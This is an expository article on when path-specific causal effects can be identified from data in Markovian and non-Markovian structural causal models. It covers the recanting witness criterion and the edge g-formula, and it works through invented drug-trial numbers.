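# Identifying path-specific effects in Markovian and non-Markovian causal models

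## Causal models, interventions and identifiability

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect on an outcome that travels along chosen routes in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to the things they influence. For example, a drug may help patients directly but also make some of them sick, so they stop taking it and recover less often. The drug's total effect includes both routes, while a path-specific effect isolates one of them. The idea comes from mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out which of these effects researchers can compute from experiments and which they cannot, however many experiments they run.

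A researcher cannot give a patient a drug along one causal path and withhold it along another, so they have to combine other kinds of data with assumptions about what causes what. A path-specific effect is identified if the data and assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Identification comes before estimation, because a larger sample cannot help if several values are compatible with both the data and the assumptions.

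### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of measured variables V, unmeasured exogenous variables U whose values come from outside the model, a probability distribution over U, and one function for each measured variable. Each function computes its variable from other measured variables and some of the exogenous ones. The functions are deterministic, so all randomness in the model comes from U.

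Take a trial in which a coin toss assigns each patient to a new drug (A=1) or the standard one (A=0). L records whether the patient has a side effect, M whether the patient adheres to the treatment, and Y whether the patient recovers. The functions are

$$A=f_A(U_A),\quad L=f_L(A,U_L),\quad M=f_M(A,L,U_M),\quad Y=f_Y(A,L,M,U_Y).$$

The graph has a node for each measured variable, and each variable receives an arrow from every measured variable that appears in its function. Here A points to L, M and Y, L points to M and Y, and M points to Y, so all six possible arrows are present. The variables with arrows into Y are Y's parents. The theory requires that no chain of arrows lead back to its starting point. An arrow means only that a direct influence is possible, since a function may ignore one of its inputs. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules out a direct influence.

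These invented numbers complete the example:

| Drug | Side effect | Share of that drug's patients | Chance of adhering | Chance of recovery if adhering | Chance of recovery if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (A=0) | No (L=0) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Standard (A=0) | Yes (L=1) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New (A=1) | No (L=0) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| New (A=1) | Yes (L=1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

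The new drug works better for those who take it, but it causes more side effects, and patients who suffer them tend to stop taking it.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function, and the distribution over U, as it was. Under do(A=1) the drug model becomes

$$A=1,\quad L(1)=f_L(1,U_L),\quad M(1)=f_M(1,L(1),U_M),\quad Y(1)=f_Y(1,L(1),M(1),U_Y).$$

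The counterfactual Y(1) is the value Y would take for a particular patient if A were set to 1 and the patient's exogenous values stayed the same. In general, Y(x) is the value of Y under do(x), and P(y | do(x)) is its distribution over the population. In the example, averaging over the table's rows gives a recovery rate of 0.60 under do(A=1) and 0.50 under do(A=0), so the total effect of the new drug is 0.10.

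For a patient who received the new drug, Y(1) is the observed Y and Y(0) is missing. Researchers call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Shpitser (2020), in *Identification in Causal Models With Hidden Variables*, reviews the assumptions that let researchers reason about such missing values.

### Markovian and non-Markovian models

Avin and colleagues call a model Markovian if each exogenous variable enters at most one function. A model is non-Markovian if some exogenous variable enters two or more. The drug model as written is Markovian, since $U_L$ feeds only L, $U_M$ only M, and so on. But if conscientious patients both adhere more and look after themselves better in other ways, then conscientiousness is an exogenous variable that M and Y share, and the model is non-Markovian. Graphs usually omit unshared exogenous variables and show a shared one as a two-headed arrow between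 the variables it feeds, here M ↔ Y.

The definition needs one more condition, which Avin and colleagues do not spell out: the exogenous variables must be mutually independent. If $U_M$ and $U_Y$ were separate variables but correlated, they would tie M to Y just as a shared variable does. Their proofs rely on the condition, since they use the fact that two variables in a Markovian model become independent once an experimenter sets all their parents. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) writes both requirements into its definition. (A weaker reading of the same graph also exists, which claims independence only within a single intervention, and path-specific effects turn out to be sensitive to the choice.)

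A causal model is Markovian if each variable in its graph is independent of all its non-descendants once its parents are known, as Tian and Pearl (2002) state in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*. A variable's non-descendants are the variables that no chain of arrows from it can reach. A Markovian model can still include direct effects from the distant past. In the drug model, for example, Y depends directly on A, L and M, however long ago the coin toss was. A memoryless chain is the special case where each state's only parent is the state before it.

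Much of the literature calls models with shared exogenous variables "semi-Markovian", but definitions vary. Avin and colleagues apply the term to every model that is not Markovian. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, let each exogenous variable enter at most two functions, and Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, require each hidden common cause to enter exactly two. The narrower definitions lose little generality, because any model with hidden variables has a counterpart in which each hidden variable has two children and the causal relations among the measured variables are preserved.

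### Identifiability depends on the data

A quantity is identifiable from a data source if it has the same value in every model that agrees with the graph and with that source. The two most important sources are the observational distribution P(V) and the collection P*. P(V) is the joint distribution of the measured variables when nobody intervenes. P* contains the distribution of the measured variables under every possible intervention, on any set of variables at any values. It includes P(V), which is the distribution under the empty intervention.

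Even P* does not determine how L(0) and L(1) are related within a patient. In the table, 20% of patients would have the side effect on the standard drug and 50% on the new one. These rates are compatible with everyone who would have it on the standard drug also having it on the new one, and with nobody having it on both. Suppose $U_L$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and L(1) is 1 when $U_L$ is below 0.5. The first case arises if L(0) is 1 when $U_L$ is below 0.2, and the second if L(0) is 1 when $U_L$ is above 0.8. Both versions of $f_L$ give the same distribution of results in every experiment, because no experiment observes L(0) and L(1) in one patient. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels, seeing, doing and imagining. P(V) belongs to the first, P* to the second, and questions about L(0) and L(1)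 together to the third.

A quantity is not identifiable if two models with the same graph and the same data give it different values. Researchers usually show that a quantity is identifiable by deriving a formula for it from the data, although the definition requires only that its value be unique. Kivva and colleagues found an identifiable quantity that cannot be derived with the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions with interventions, even when combined with the ordinary rules of probability. In their graph, which has four measured variables and one hidden variable, three distributions of pairs of variables determine the distribution of a fourth pair. For the classical problem of computing P(y | do(x)) from P(V), the do-calculus is sufficient whenever an answer exists.

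Without a causal graph, observational data are rarely enough to answer causal questions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues that the observational distribution P(V) underdetermines the results of interventions for almost all structural causal models. The validity of any identification formula therefore depends on which arrows the researcher drew and left out beforehand.

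### What observational data give in a Markovian model

In a Markovian model with a known graph, P(V) determines all of P*, provided the data contain the needed combinations of values. The joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. In the drug example,

$$P(a,l,m,y)=P(a)\,P(l\mid a)\,P(m\mid a,l)\,P(y\mid a,l,m).$$

In the factor for M, the parents A and L depend only on $U_A$ and $U_L$, which are independent of $U_M$. Learning that A=1 and L=0 therefore doesn't change the distribution of $U_M$, so the observed frequency P(m | A=1, L=0) equals the probability that $f_M(1,0,U_M)=m$. This probability would be the same if an experimenter had set A and L to those values. The same argument works for every factor here, but it fails when two functions share an exogenous variable.

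An intervention replaces the functions of some variables T with constants and leaves the other functions alone. In the product, this deletes the factors of T and keeps the rest:

$$P(v\mid do(t))=\prod_{V_i\notin T}P(v_i\mid pa_i)\quad\text{for every } v \text{ that agrees with } t,$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$. Values that disagree with t get probability zero. This is the truncated factorization.

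Suppose a clinic could give everyone the new drug and make everyone adhere. Deleting the factors for A and M and summing over the side effect gives

$$P(Y=1\mid do(A=1,M=1))=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70.$$

Among trial patients who took the new drug and adhered of their own accord, the recovery rate is 0.80. These patients are a selected group, since only a quarter of them have the side effect, compared with half of everyone on the new drug. The truncated factorization corrects for this by weighting the side effect by its rate among everyone on the new drug.

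The condition on combinations of values is called positivity. If no patient with a side effect had adhered to the new drug, we could not learn from the trial how such patients fare when they adhere, and the second term of that sum would be undefined. Tian and Pearl use the strictest version in their definition of identifiability, considering only distributions where every combination of measured values has positive probability. This is convenient but stronger than most calculations need. For instance, the total effect of the drug could still be calculated without the missing group, because a combination that never arises under do(A=1) gets weight zero in that calculation.

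Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024) show in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* that two correct formulas for the same effect can require different combinations of variable values to occur, so one may be usable on a dataset where the other is not. Still, according to *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), most causal effects would not be identifiable without any positivity constraint.

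### The bow-arc

The simplest graph in which P(V) does not identify a causal effect has two measured variables, a treatment X with an arrow to an outcome Y, and an exogenous variable that affects both. It is called the "bow-arc" graph because the arrow and the two-headed arc above it, which represents the exogenous variable, look like a bow. Shpitser and Pearl use a pair of models to prove that P(y | do(x)) is not identifiable from P(V) in this graph. In both models, the shared variable U is a fair coin and X copies it. A second coin, W, affects only Y and ensures that all combinations of X and Y occur.

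| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y if W lands heads | 1 | 1 |
| Y if W lands tails | 1 if U and X differ, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Observed share of each of the four combinations of X and Y | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that Y=1 under do(X=0) or do(X=1) | 3/4 | 1/2 |

When nobody intervenes, X always equals U, so the rule that distinguishes Model 1 never applies and the two models produce identical data. Setting X by hand breaks its link with U, so X and U differ half the time, and Y responds only in Model 1.

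In this pair, switching X from 0 to 1 does not change the rate of Y in either model, but the rate itself differs between them. A small change makes the effect differ too. Let X copy U again. Let Y copy X in one model and U in the other, and in both let an independent chance event flip Y a quarter of the time. X and Y then match in three quarters of the observed cases in both models. But switching X from 0 to 1 raises the chance that Y=1 from one quarter to three quarters in the first model and does not change it in the second. Shpitser and Pearl illustrate this with the old puzzle over smoking and lung cancer, which could go together because smoking causes cancer or because the same genes incline people to both. More observational data of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, but an experiment on X would.

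An effect can sometimes be computed from P(V) even when variables share an exogenous variable. Tian and Pearl prove that P(V) determines the effect of a single variable X on all the others jointly if and only if no chain of two-headed arrows links X to any variable it points to directly. Such chains sort the measured variables into groups called districts, which are important in non-Markovian models. For example, if X and Y share an exogenous variable, the effect of X on Y is still computable when X affects Y only through a third variable Z that shares no exogenous variable with either.

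In the drug trial, a coin toss assigns the drug, so no two-headed arrow touches A, and the drug's total effect is identifiable whatever unmeasured causes L, M and Y share. But adherence is not randomized. If conscientiousness affects both M and Y, the graph contains a bow-arc from M to Y, and the figure of 0.70 for a clinic that makes everyone adhere no longer follows from the trial's data.

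## What an effect along chosen paths is

A clinic that makes every patient adhere also closes one of the routes by which the two drugs can differ. Adherence is then the same on both drugs, so any remaining difference in recovery must come by other routes. Researchers call this difference the controlled direct effect:

$$CDE(m)=E[Y(1,m)]-E[Y(0,m)].$$

Here Y(a,m) is the outcome when A is set to a and the mediator M (the variable in between) is set to m for everyone, and E is the population average. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that there is a separate effect for every value m. For example, a drug may work well if everyone adheres and do nothing if nobody does. An experimenter who can randomize both the drug and adherence can measure each effect.

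There is no controlled indirect effect. To isolate the effect through M, the experimenter would have to switch off the arrow from A to Y, but no variable lies on that arrow to hold fixed. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't work either. Suppose half of all patients adhere whichever drug they get, and the new drug cures exactly those who adhere, while the standard drug cures nobody. The total effect is 0.5 and the controlled direct effect with everyone adhering is 1. Subtraction gives an effect through adherence of −0.5, although the drug has no influence on adherence.

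### Natural direct and indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and later Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, avoided this problem by holding each person's mediator at the level it would have had on the baseline treatment. The resulting outcome, Y(1, M(0)), is called a nested counterfactual because one of its inputs is itself a counterfactual value. In the drug trial, it is a patient's recovery on the new drug if the patient adhered exactly as he or she would have on the standard drug. In a structural causal model, we compute it from the patient's exogenous values by finding M under do(A=0), then finding Y with A set to 1 and M set to the value just found.

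The natural direct and indirect effects compare such outcomes with the baseline outcome Y(0), which is the same as Y(0, M(0)):

$$NDE=E[Y(1,M(0))]-E[Y(0)],\qquad NIE=E[Y(0,M(1))]-E[Y(0)].$$

Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is not zero when the patient is made to take aspirin.

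In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. If the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work after a redesign that stops it from causing headaches, the controlled direct effect is of little use. It describes a population where everyone takes the same dose of aspirin, but in the real population people would still take aspirin for headaches the drug didn't cause. The natural direct effect describes this case. Setting headache to zero for everyone would not describe it, because the redesign removes only the drug's influence on headaches.

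Y(1, M(0)) involves both treatments at once, so no experiment on A and M can produce it directly unless the patient can somehow return to the original state between treatments.

### Effects along any set of paths

The graph of the drug trial has four paths from A to Y, and a researcher may want the effect along any subset of them. Pearl's general definition works with arrows. The researcher selects a set of arrows g that make up the chosen paths. Each function then receives a parent's current value through a selected arrow, and through an unselected arrow the value that the parent would have had at baseline:

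$$f_i^*(pa_i,u)=f_i\big(pa_i(g),\,pa_i^*(\bar g),\,u\big).$$

Here $pa_i(g)$ are the values of the parents whose arrows are selected, and $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are the values the other parents would take under do(A=0), for the same exogenous values u. The path-specific effect is the total effect of A on Y in this modified model.

Take the path A→L→M→Y, the route through side effects and then adherence. The arrows A→M, A→Y and L→Y are unselected, so the modified model is

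$$L=f_L(A,U_L),\quad M=f_M(0,L,U_M),\quad Y=f_Y(0,L(0),M,U_Y).$$

Setting A to 1 along only the selected path gives Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1))). The unselected arrows stay in the model and carry baseline values. Deleting them would change the model more, because patients on the standard drug also have side effects, which still affect recovery.

Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, builds the same counterfactual by working backwards from Y:

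1. Give every parent with an unselected arrow into Y its baseline value.
2. If A has a selected arrow into Y, give A its active value there.
3. For any other parent with a selected arrow, apply the same rule again with that parent in the place of Y.

Ou, He and Nabi (2026), in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, state the rule path by path. They expand Y backwards until only treatment values and exogenous variables are left. In the drug trial the expansion is

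$$Y\big(a_1,\;L(a_2),\;M(a_3,L(a_4))\big).$$

Each appearance of the treatment corresponds to one path from A to Y and takes the active value if the researcher chose that path and the baseline value otherwise.

| Chosen path | Treatment value it sets | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| A→Y | $a_1$ | Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))) |
| A→L→Y | $a_2$ | Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(0))) |
| A→M→Y | $a_3$ | Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) |
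| A→L→M→Y | $a_4$ | Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1))) |

L appears twice in the expansion, once as a direct input to Y and once as an input to M. Both appearances have the same $U_L$ but can have different treatment values, in which case the expansion uses two values of L for a single patient.

In this graph, selecting arrows is equivalent to selecting paths. In larger graphs the two can differ. If two chosen paths meet at a variable and then separate, their arrows also form paths that switch from one to the other, which the researcher may not have wanted. The rule of Ou and colleagues still applies because it checks each path as a whole.

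### The AZT example

Avin and colleagues illustrate the definition with AZT (A), a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia (P) and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics (B) for the pneumonia and painkillers (K) for the headaches. A, P, B and K affect survival (S) directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers, so the outcome is S(a,p,b,k).

The natural direct effect is the effect AZT would have on survival if it had no side effects, and it uses S(1, P(0), B(0), K(0)). The natural indirect effect is the effect of the side effects alone, and it uses S(0, P(1), B(1), K(1)). If a researcher suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly, the relevant outcome is survival on AZT when patients take antibiotics as they would have without AZT and everything else responds to AZT as usual. This outcome, S(1, P(1), B(0), K(1)), gives neither a direct nor an indirect effect,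 because pneumonia and painkillers respond to AZT and antibiotics do not. The difference between it and S(1) is the part of the total effect that depends on the change in antibiotic use.

A similar counterfactual holds painkillers at their baseline level. In a Markovian model, experiments can determine the painkiller version but not the antibiotic one. The recanting witness criterion gives the precise reason.

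### Linear models and interactions

Path-specific effects are simple if every function is linear:

$$L=\delta_0+\delta_1A+\varepsilon_L,\quad M=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2L+\varepsilon_M,\quad Y=\alpha_0+\alpha_1A+\alpha_2M+\alpha_3L+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Substituting the four treatment values into these equations gives

$$Y=\text{constant}+\alpha_1a_1+\alpha_3\delta_1a_2+\alpha_2\beta_1a_3+\alpha_2\beta_2\delta_1a_4+\text{noise}.$$

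Each path contributes the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the effect along several paths is the sum of their products. This rule of path analysis goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. The contribution of a path doesn't depend on whether the other paths are active. But the coefficients must be those of the structural functions. Shpitser shows that if L and Y share an unmeasured cause, a regression of Y on A, L and M gives values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_3$ with no causal meaning.

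The product rule fails when one variable changes the effect of another. A new set of invented probabilities for the drug trial, which replaces the earlier table, includes one such interaction. The chance of a side effect is 0.2 on the standard drug and 0.6 on the new one, and

$$P(M=1)=0.9-0.4L-0.1A,\qquad P(Y=1)=0.2+0.2A+0.4M-0.2LM.$$

| Drug | Side effect | Share of that drug's patients | Chance of adhering | Chance of recovery if adhering | Chance of recovery if not |
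|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (A=0) | No (L=0) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Standard (A=0) | Yes (L=1) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New (A=1) | No (L=0) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| New (A=1) | Yes (L=1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The new drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 whatever else happens. It also makes the side effect more common, and it separately lowers adherence by 0.1, perhaps because patients have to take it more often. Because of the LM interaction term, adherence adds 0.4 to the chance of recovery for patients without the side effect but only 0.2 for those with it. The recovery rate is 0.508 on the standard drug and 0.576 on the new one, so the total effect is 0.068.

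The effect along A→Y is 0.2. Assuming the model is Markovian, the effect along A→M→Y is −0.036. This is smaller in magnitude than the product of the coefficients, −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04, because a fifth of patients have the side effect at baseline and lose only half as much from poor adherence.

For paths through L there is a further complication. The interaction multiplies the L that goes directly to Y by M, which itself depends on L. The average outcome therefore contains the term

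$$0.08\times P\big(L(a_2)=1\text{ and }L(a_4)=1\big).$$

If $a_2$ and $a_4$ are equal, this is 0.08 times the side-effect rate on one drug. If they differ, it depends on how many patients would have the side effect on both drugs, which we cannot learn from any experiment. So neither the effect along A→L→Y alone nor the effect along A→L→M→Y alone is identifiable here. The joint effect along both paths is identifiable because it requires only the recovery rate for patients who have the new drug's side-effect rate and are otherwise on the standard drug, which is 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.404. The baseline rate is 0.508, so the joint effect is −0.104.

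### Why decompositions depend on order

Researchers often want to know how much of a total effect each path accounts for. Let $Y_\pi$ be the counterfactual for a chosen set of paths π. Shpitser splits the total effect as

$$E[Y(1)]-E[Y(0)]=\big(E[Y_\pi]-E[Y(0)]\big)+\big(E[Y(1)]-E[Y_\pi]\big),$$

where the first bracket is the effect along π and the second the effect along the remaining paths. The sum is always correct because $E[Y_\pi]$ cancels. But the two brackets use different reference points. The paths in π switch to the active value while all others are at baseline, and the remaining paths switch when those in π are already active. If we measure both from the baseline, they need not add up to the total.

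In the drug trial, let π be the two paths through L:

| Reference points | Paths through L | A→Y and A→M→Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through L switch first | −0.104 | 0.172 | 0.068 |
| Paths through L switch last | −0.096 | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| Both measured from baseline | −0.104 | 0.164 | 0.060 |

The missing 0.008 comes from the interaction. The new drug gives an extra 40% of patients the side effect, which reduces the benefit of adhering by 0.2. But the drug also directly reduces adherence by 0.1, so this loss affects fewer patients. The difference is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008.

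The gap can be much larger. Suppose that aspirin does nothing for Pearl's patient without the drug. The patient recovers with the drug and not without it, so the total effect is 1, yet the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero. Robins and Greenland's distinction between "pure" and "total" effects helps here. A pure effect switches one path while the other is at baseline, and a total one switches it while the other is active. For this patient, the pure direct effect of 0 and the total indirect effect of 1 add up to 1, and so do the total direct effect of 1 and the pure indirect effect of 0. We can credit the whole recovery to either path, since it needs both the drug and the aspirin. (Pearl uses "indirect effect" for the pure version and Shpitser for the total one, so their numbers for the same data can differ.)

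The number of possible decompositions grows quickly with the number of mediators. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) counted them in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* for a graph like that of the drug trial. Each of the four paths has eight versions, depending on whether each of the other three is active or at baseline. Of the 4,096 ways to pick one version per path, exactly 24 always add up to the total effect, one for each order in which the four paths can switch. With three mediators there are eight paths and 40,320 orders. Daniel and colleagues also warn against measuring all paths from baseline and reporting each as a share of their sum, as one earlier paper did, because that sum is generally not the total effect.

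A researcher therefore has to choose between two approaches. Fixing the order of the paths in advance makes their effects add up to the total effect, but the researcher has to justify the order. If each path is measured from baseline instead, the effects need not add up. Daniel and colleagues find this second approach natural when comparing a new treatment with a standard one, because the other paths then stay as they would be under standard care. They also propose averaging each path's effect over all 24 orders, which makes the effects add up again, but they know of no experiment that these averages would describe when there are two or more mediators.

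In practice, how much the choice of decomposition matters depends on how strong the interactions are. Daniel and colleagues estimated all 32 effects of heavy drinking on blood pressure among 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk, with body mass index and a liver enzyme as mediators. The total effect was 7.63 mmHg. The eight versions of the direct effect ranged only from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg, and those of the effect through the enzyme alone from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, so all 24 decompositions were similar. Evidence of interactions in these data was weak.

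## Markovian models: the recanting witness criterion

Daniel and colleagues estimated 32 effects of heavy drinking, but the data determine only eight of them, even if the model is Markovian and the sample unlimited. To estimate the rest, the researchers had to assume a value for the correlation between a man's body mass index if he drank heavily and his body mass index if he did not. Likewise, in the drug trial, the data determine the effects along A→Y and A→M→Y but not those along A→L→Y and A→L→M→Y. Avin and colleagues found the property of the graph that determines which effects can be identified.

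### The criterion

Take a set of selected arrows g, as in the definition of a path-specific effect of A on Y. A variable R other than A is a recanting witness if the graph contains

- a path of selected arrows from A to R,
- a path of selected arrows from R to Y, and
- another path from R to Y that includes an unselected arrow.

If there is a recanting witness, even the complete set of experiments P* does not identify the effect. If there is none and the model is Markovian, P* identifies the effect, and so does P(V), because P(V) determines P* in a Markovian model. R is called a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it would have to respond to the active treatment along one path and to the baseline treatment along another.

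This explains the difference between the two AZT questions. Keeping antibiotics at their baseline level means leaving the arrow B→S unselected. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it responds to AZT and affects survival both directly, along selected arrows, and through antibiotics, along the unselected one. Keeping painkillers at their baseline level creates no recanting witness, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

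To apply the criterion, it is enough to look at the arrows that leave A. If R is a recanting witness, then so is the first variable after A on the chosen path to R, since both of R's routes to Y continue from it. In a Markovian model, a path-specific effect is therefore identifiable if and only if no arrow out of A begins both a chosen path and an unchosen one. Robins and colleagues call a counterfactual that breaks this rule "edge inconsistent".

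In the drug trial, A→L is the only arrow that begins two paths, A→L→Y and A→L→M→Y. Choosing one of them without the other makes L a recanting witness. This also happens in ordinary mediation analysis, because the natural indirect effect through adherence includes A→L→M→Y but not A→L→Y. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that adjusting for L, as an analyst normally would for a common cause of M and Y, doesn't work here because it blocks A→L→M→Y, which is part of the effect we want to measure. Its example is an intervention that may improve mental health by helping people find work. If the intervention also changes people's self-efficacy, and self-efficacy affects both their chances of finding work and their mental health, then self-efficacy plays the role of L.

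Whether a variable is a recanting witness depends on which paths the researcher chose. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses the term for a first mediator that affects both a second mediator and the outcome, although the effect it studies, the counterpart of A→M→Y, runs only through the second mediator. This effect is identifiable when the first mediator is measured, because that mediator stays at its baseline value whether it is affecting the second mediator or the outcome.

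### Two rules for rewriting the graph

Avin and colleagues prove the positive half of the criterion by moving the unselected arrows towards the treatment. They use two rules, neither of which changes the effect:

1. If every arrow out of a variable V is unselected, select all of them and unselect every arrow into V instead. V's children received its baseline value before the change. They still do, because V itself now takes its baseline value.
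2. If every path from A to Y through an unselected arrow has another unselected arrow closer to A, select the arrow. The variable at its tail already has its baseline value, so the arrow carries that value either way.

In the painkiller question, K→S is unselected. K and H (headaches) each have only one outgoing arrow, so Rule 1 moves the restriction from K→S to H→K and then to A→H. Keeping painkillers at their baseline level is therefore the same as letting headaches develop as if the patient had not taken AZT. In the antibiotic question, Rule 1 moves the restriction from B→S to P→B, where it stops because P→S is selected.

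Eventually neither rule applies. Suppose some unselected arrow still leaves a variable other than A, and choose one whose tail R is as far downstream as possible, so that every arrow further downstream is selected. Rule 2 doesn't apply, so a path of selected arrows leads from A to R. Rule 1 doesn't apply, so R also has a selected outgoing arrow. R is therefore a recanting witness. The rules neither create nor remove witnesses, so if there was none at the start, every remaining unselected arrow leaves A itself.

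An identifiable effect therefore switches only arrows that leave the treatment $A$. Each child of $A$ receives either the active or the baseline value of $A$, and everything further downstream follows from the children's values. The drug trial has four paths and three arrows out of $A$, so $2^3=8$ of the $2^4=16$ subsets of its paths are identifiable. The AZT graph also has four paths and three arrows out of $A$, so it has the same number of identifiable subsets.

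The identifiable share of path-specific effects shrinks quickly as mediators are added. *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (Zhou, 2020) considers $K$ mediators in a fixed order, each of which can affect all later ones. There are $2^K$ paths and $2^{2^K}$ subsets of them. The treatment has only $K+1$ outgoing arrows, so $2^{K+1}$ of these subsets are identifiable. With three mediators, this is 16 out of 256.

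Some methods avoid the problem by not defining the other combinations. In *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, Kundu, Chen and Song (2026) give each mediator a single exposure value wherever it appears. In their running example, exposure to a toxicant such as lead before birth may affect later body mass index through birth weight and then a blood lipid marker. Their approach combines the path through birth weight alone with the path through birth weight and lipids.

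Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, distinguish interventions that set a variable to one value everywhere, interventions that set it separately for each arrow, and interventions that set it separately for each path. They show that a Markovian model identifies the results of arrow-by-arrow interventions. The results of a path-by-path intervention are identifiable only if we can rewrite it as an arrow-by-arrow one.

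If patients receive treatment repeatedly, the rule applies to each treatment separately. Ou and colleagues consider only paths that start at one treatment and contain no others. A variable is a recanting witness if, for some treatment whose active and baseline values differ, a chosen path and an unchosen path both start with the arrow from that treatment to the variable. A variable can therefore receive the active value of the first treatment and the baseline value of the second without conflict.

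### The edge g-formula

Once each child of A has a single treatment value, we can derive a formula for the effect in two steps. In the drug trial, the general counterfactual is $Y(a_1,L(a_2),M(a_3,L(a_4)))$, and the condition is $a_2=a_4$. This outcome equals y if, for some values l and m,

$$L(a_2)=l,\quad M(a_3,l)=m,\quad Y(a_1,l,m)=y.$$

The first step uses independence. With their inputs fixed, these three counterfactuals depend only on $U_L$, $U_M$ and $U_Y$ respectively, which are independent in a Markovian model. The probability that all three equations hold is therefore a product:

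$$P(L(a_2)=l)\;P(M(a_3,l)=m)\;P(Y(a_1,l,m)=y).$$

This step relies on an assumption that experiments cannot check, because $M(a_3,l)$ and $Y(a_1,l,m)$ belong to conflicting interventions when $a_3$ and $a_1$ differ.

Each factor now involves only one intervention, so a sufficiently flexible experimenter could measure it. Avin and colleagues stop here, since they assume access to all experiments. The painkiller question, for instance, reduces to

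$$P(S=s)=\sum_h P(s\mid do(A=1,H=h))\;P(h\mid do(A=0)).$$

This formula combines survival on AZT at each level of headaches with the frequency of headaches without AZT. The first comes from an experiment that sets both AZT and headaches, and the second from one that withholds AZT.

The second step replaces the experiments with observed frequencies. In a Markovian model, the distribution of a variable when an experimenter sets its parents equals its observed distribution given those parents, so $P(M(a_3,l)=m)=P(m\mid A=a_3,L=l)$, and similarly for L and Y. Summing over l and m gives

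$$P(Y=y)=\sum_{l,m}P(y\mid a_1,l,m)\;P(m\mid a_3,l)\;P(l\mid a_2),$$

where Y on the left stands for the counterfactual outcome.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the general version the edge g-formula. Let $a_i$ be the active value if the arrow from A to $V_i$ begins a chosen path, and the baseline value otherwise. Then

$$P(Y_\pi=y)=\sum\;\prod_{V_i\neq A}P(v_i\mid a_i,\,pa_i\setminus a),$$

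where the sum runs over all measured variables except A and Y, and $pa_i\setminus a$ are the values of $V_i$'s parents other than A. If A is not a parent of $V_i$, $a_i$ drops out of that factor. The truncated factorization is the special case where every arrow out of A carries the same value.

The formula requires a positivity condition. To find the effect along A→Y, for example, we need recovery rates on the new drug for every combination of side effect and adherence that occurs on the standard drug. If treatment was not randomized but depended only on measured pretreatment variables, Zhou's version of the formula conditions each factor on these variables and averages over their distribution.

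For the effect along A→M→Y, we use the side-effect rate and the recovery rates of the standard drug, and the adherence rates of the new one. Patients without the side effect adhere with probability 0.8 and recover with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Patients with it adhere with probability 0.4 and recover with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. The average is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.472, which is 0.036 below the baseline rate of 0.508. These are all eight identifiable combinations:

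| Arrows that carry the active value | Average recovery | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0 |
| A→Y | 0.708 | +0.200 |
| A→M | 0.472 | −0.036 |
| A→L | 0.404 | −0.104 |
| A→Y and A→M | 0.672 | +0.164 |
| A→Y and A→L | 0.604 | +0.096 |
| A→M and A→L | 0.376 | −0.132 |
| All three | 0.576 | +0.068 |

The effects of the three single arrows add up to 0.060, 0.008 less than the total effect, because side effects and adherence interact. Switching A→M lowers recovery by 0.036 when A→L is at baseline (0.508 to 0.472) but by 0.028 when A→L is active (0.404 to 0.376).

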